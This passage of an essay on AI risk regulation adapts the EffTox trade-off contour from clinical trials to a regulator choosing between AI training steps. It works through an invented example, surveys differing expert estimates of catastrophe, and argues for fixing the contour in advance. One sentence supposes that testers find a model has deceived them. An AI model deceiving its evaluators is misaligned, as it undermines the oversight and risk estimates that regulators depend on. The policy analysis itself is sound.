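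### Three contours, three decisions

An invented example shows how much the choice of contour could matter. Before a model is trained, a regulator defines a worthwhile benefit, such as a certain rise in productivity within two years. A small step has a 50% chance of the benefit and a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. A large step has a 90% chance of the benefit and a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. Keeping the current model adds neither benefit nor risk.

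The people who set the contour answer the same three questions that physicians answer in EffTox. If there were no risk, they would want at least a 30% chance of benefit. If the benefit were certain, they would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe. They consider a 60% chance of benefit with a 0.6% risk of catastrophe as desirable as either of these.

In Cook's formula, the fractions for the last point are 0.4/0.7 and 0.006/0.01, which give an exponent of about 1.3. The large step's fractions are 0.1/0.7 = 0.14 for benefit and 0.004/0.01 = 0.4 for risk. Raised to that exponent, they add up to 0.385. The matching root of that sum is 0.48, and subtracting it from 1 gives the large step a desirability of 0.52. The small step's desirability is 0.27.

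The next two rows of the table keep the same benefit figures but divide both tolerated risks by 10 and by 100.

| Highest risk accepted for a certain benefit | Current model | Small step | Large step | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | Large step |
| 0.1% | −0.43 | −0.04 | −3.04 | Small step |
| 0.01% | −0.43 | −4.31 | −39.0 | Current model |

All three contours are defensible. The first is close to the level at which half of the Australians refused, and the last equals HSE's yearly limit for the public if the developer takes one step a year. Much smaller changes can also affect the ranking, because the small step ranks above the large one once the risk accepted for a guaranteed benefit falls below about 0.59%.

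With the middle contour, the small step has the highest score, though it is slightly negative. This means it is a little worse than a 30% chance of benefit with no risk, so the regulator should look for an option like that before approving the small step, perhaps by waiting for more safety work. The small step still scores higher than keeping the current model because the formula heavily penalizes a lack of benefit. That penalty is reasonable for a patient who will die without treatment, but harder to justify for a society that already has useful AI models.

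### When people disagree about the odds

The formula divides the estimated risk by the tolerated risk. A critic who accepts the 1% contour but thinks each step is ten times as risky therefore gets the scores in the second row. The critic and a more cautious regulator would both choose the small step, and nobody could tell from the choice alone whether each disagreed with the developer about how large the risk is or about how much risk is acceptable.

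Disagreements about how much risk to accept and about how likely catastrophe is need different remedies. A person who would accept less risk for the same benefit hasn't made a factual mistake, and more testing wouldn't change their mind. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can't all be right, and evidence could in principle bring their estimates closer. Agreeing on a trade-off contour settles how much risk a benefit is worth, but it doesn't narrow the differences between those estimates.

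Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Noetel cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who estimate between 2% and 12% by 2100. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, and none is for a single step. But if estimates for one step differed by similar factors, the choice in the example could easily change.

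A regulator who averages the estimates still has to decide which average to use and whom to ask. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median would more than triple the estimated risk. The choice of whom to ask matters even more. Among people attending the public event, which was held at Harvard, the mean was 50.5% before it began. They had chosen to come, so their estimates are a poor guide to what others think.

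*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about core ideas in AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn about it. The survey can't show whose estimate of the risk is right.

A record without catastrophes would hardly narrow these differences, so a developer that couldn't change the contour could get the same result by arguing for a lower risk estimate. To make this harder, people who don't gain from the step should produce the estimates, and the regulator should publish them separately from the contour.

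### Setting the contour before the results arrive

Doctors and statisticians settle an EffTox contour before the first patient enrols. If they drew it after seeing the results, anyone who favoured a particular dose could choose a contour that ranked it first. The same would be easy with AI. In the example, a company that had already paid to train the large model, and might have customers waiting, would only have to persuade the regulator to accept a 1% risk instead of 0.5%.

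Ordinary risk management also sets the criteria first. Ziosi and colleagues describe a planning stage in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, and a later stage in which it compares the measured risk with them. Raman and colleagues also want limits in place before any harm occurs, and would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds to get them in time.

The regulator can still respond to new evidence after the contour is set. In the speed-limit model, the regulator's cap changes with the evidence, but the value society places on each outcome stays the same. If testers find that a model has deceived them, the regulator should raise its estimate of the risk. Lowering the tolerated risk as well would count the same evidence twice. A rival's progress may also change how much danger a step adds, so it should affect the estimates but not how much danger society would accept for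 a cure.

Some discoveries justify a new contour. The Leeds team found that its curve didn't match the clinicians' preferences and corrected it while still designing the trial, before any results could influence the change. A regulator might also learn that people had misunderstood the outcomes they were comparing. For instance, they might have imagined extinction when most of the estimated risk came from disasters that humanity would survive.

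People can also change their minds, as the Australian polls suggest. A legislature could allow for this by reviewing the contour every two years or so. It could apply stricter versions at once, and looser ones only to models that developers haven't yet begun to train. Because extinction is irreversible and a postponed step can still be taken later, this rule would be worth the delay to some benefits.
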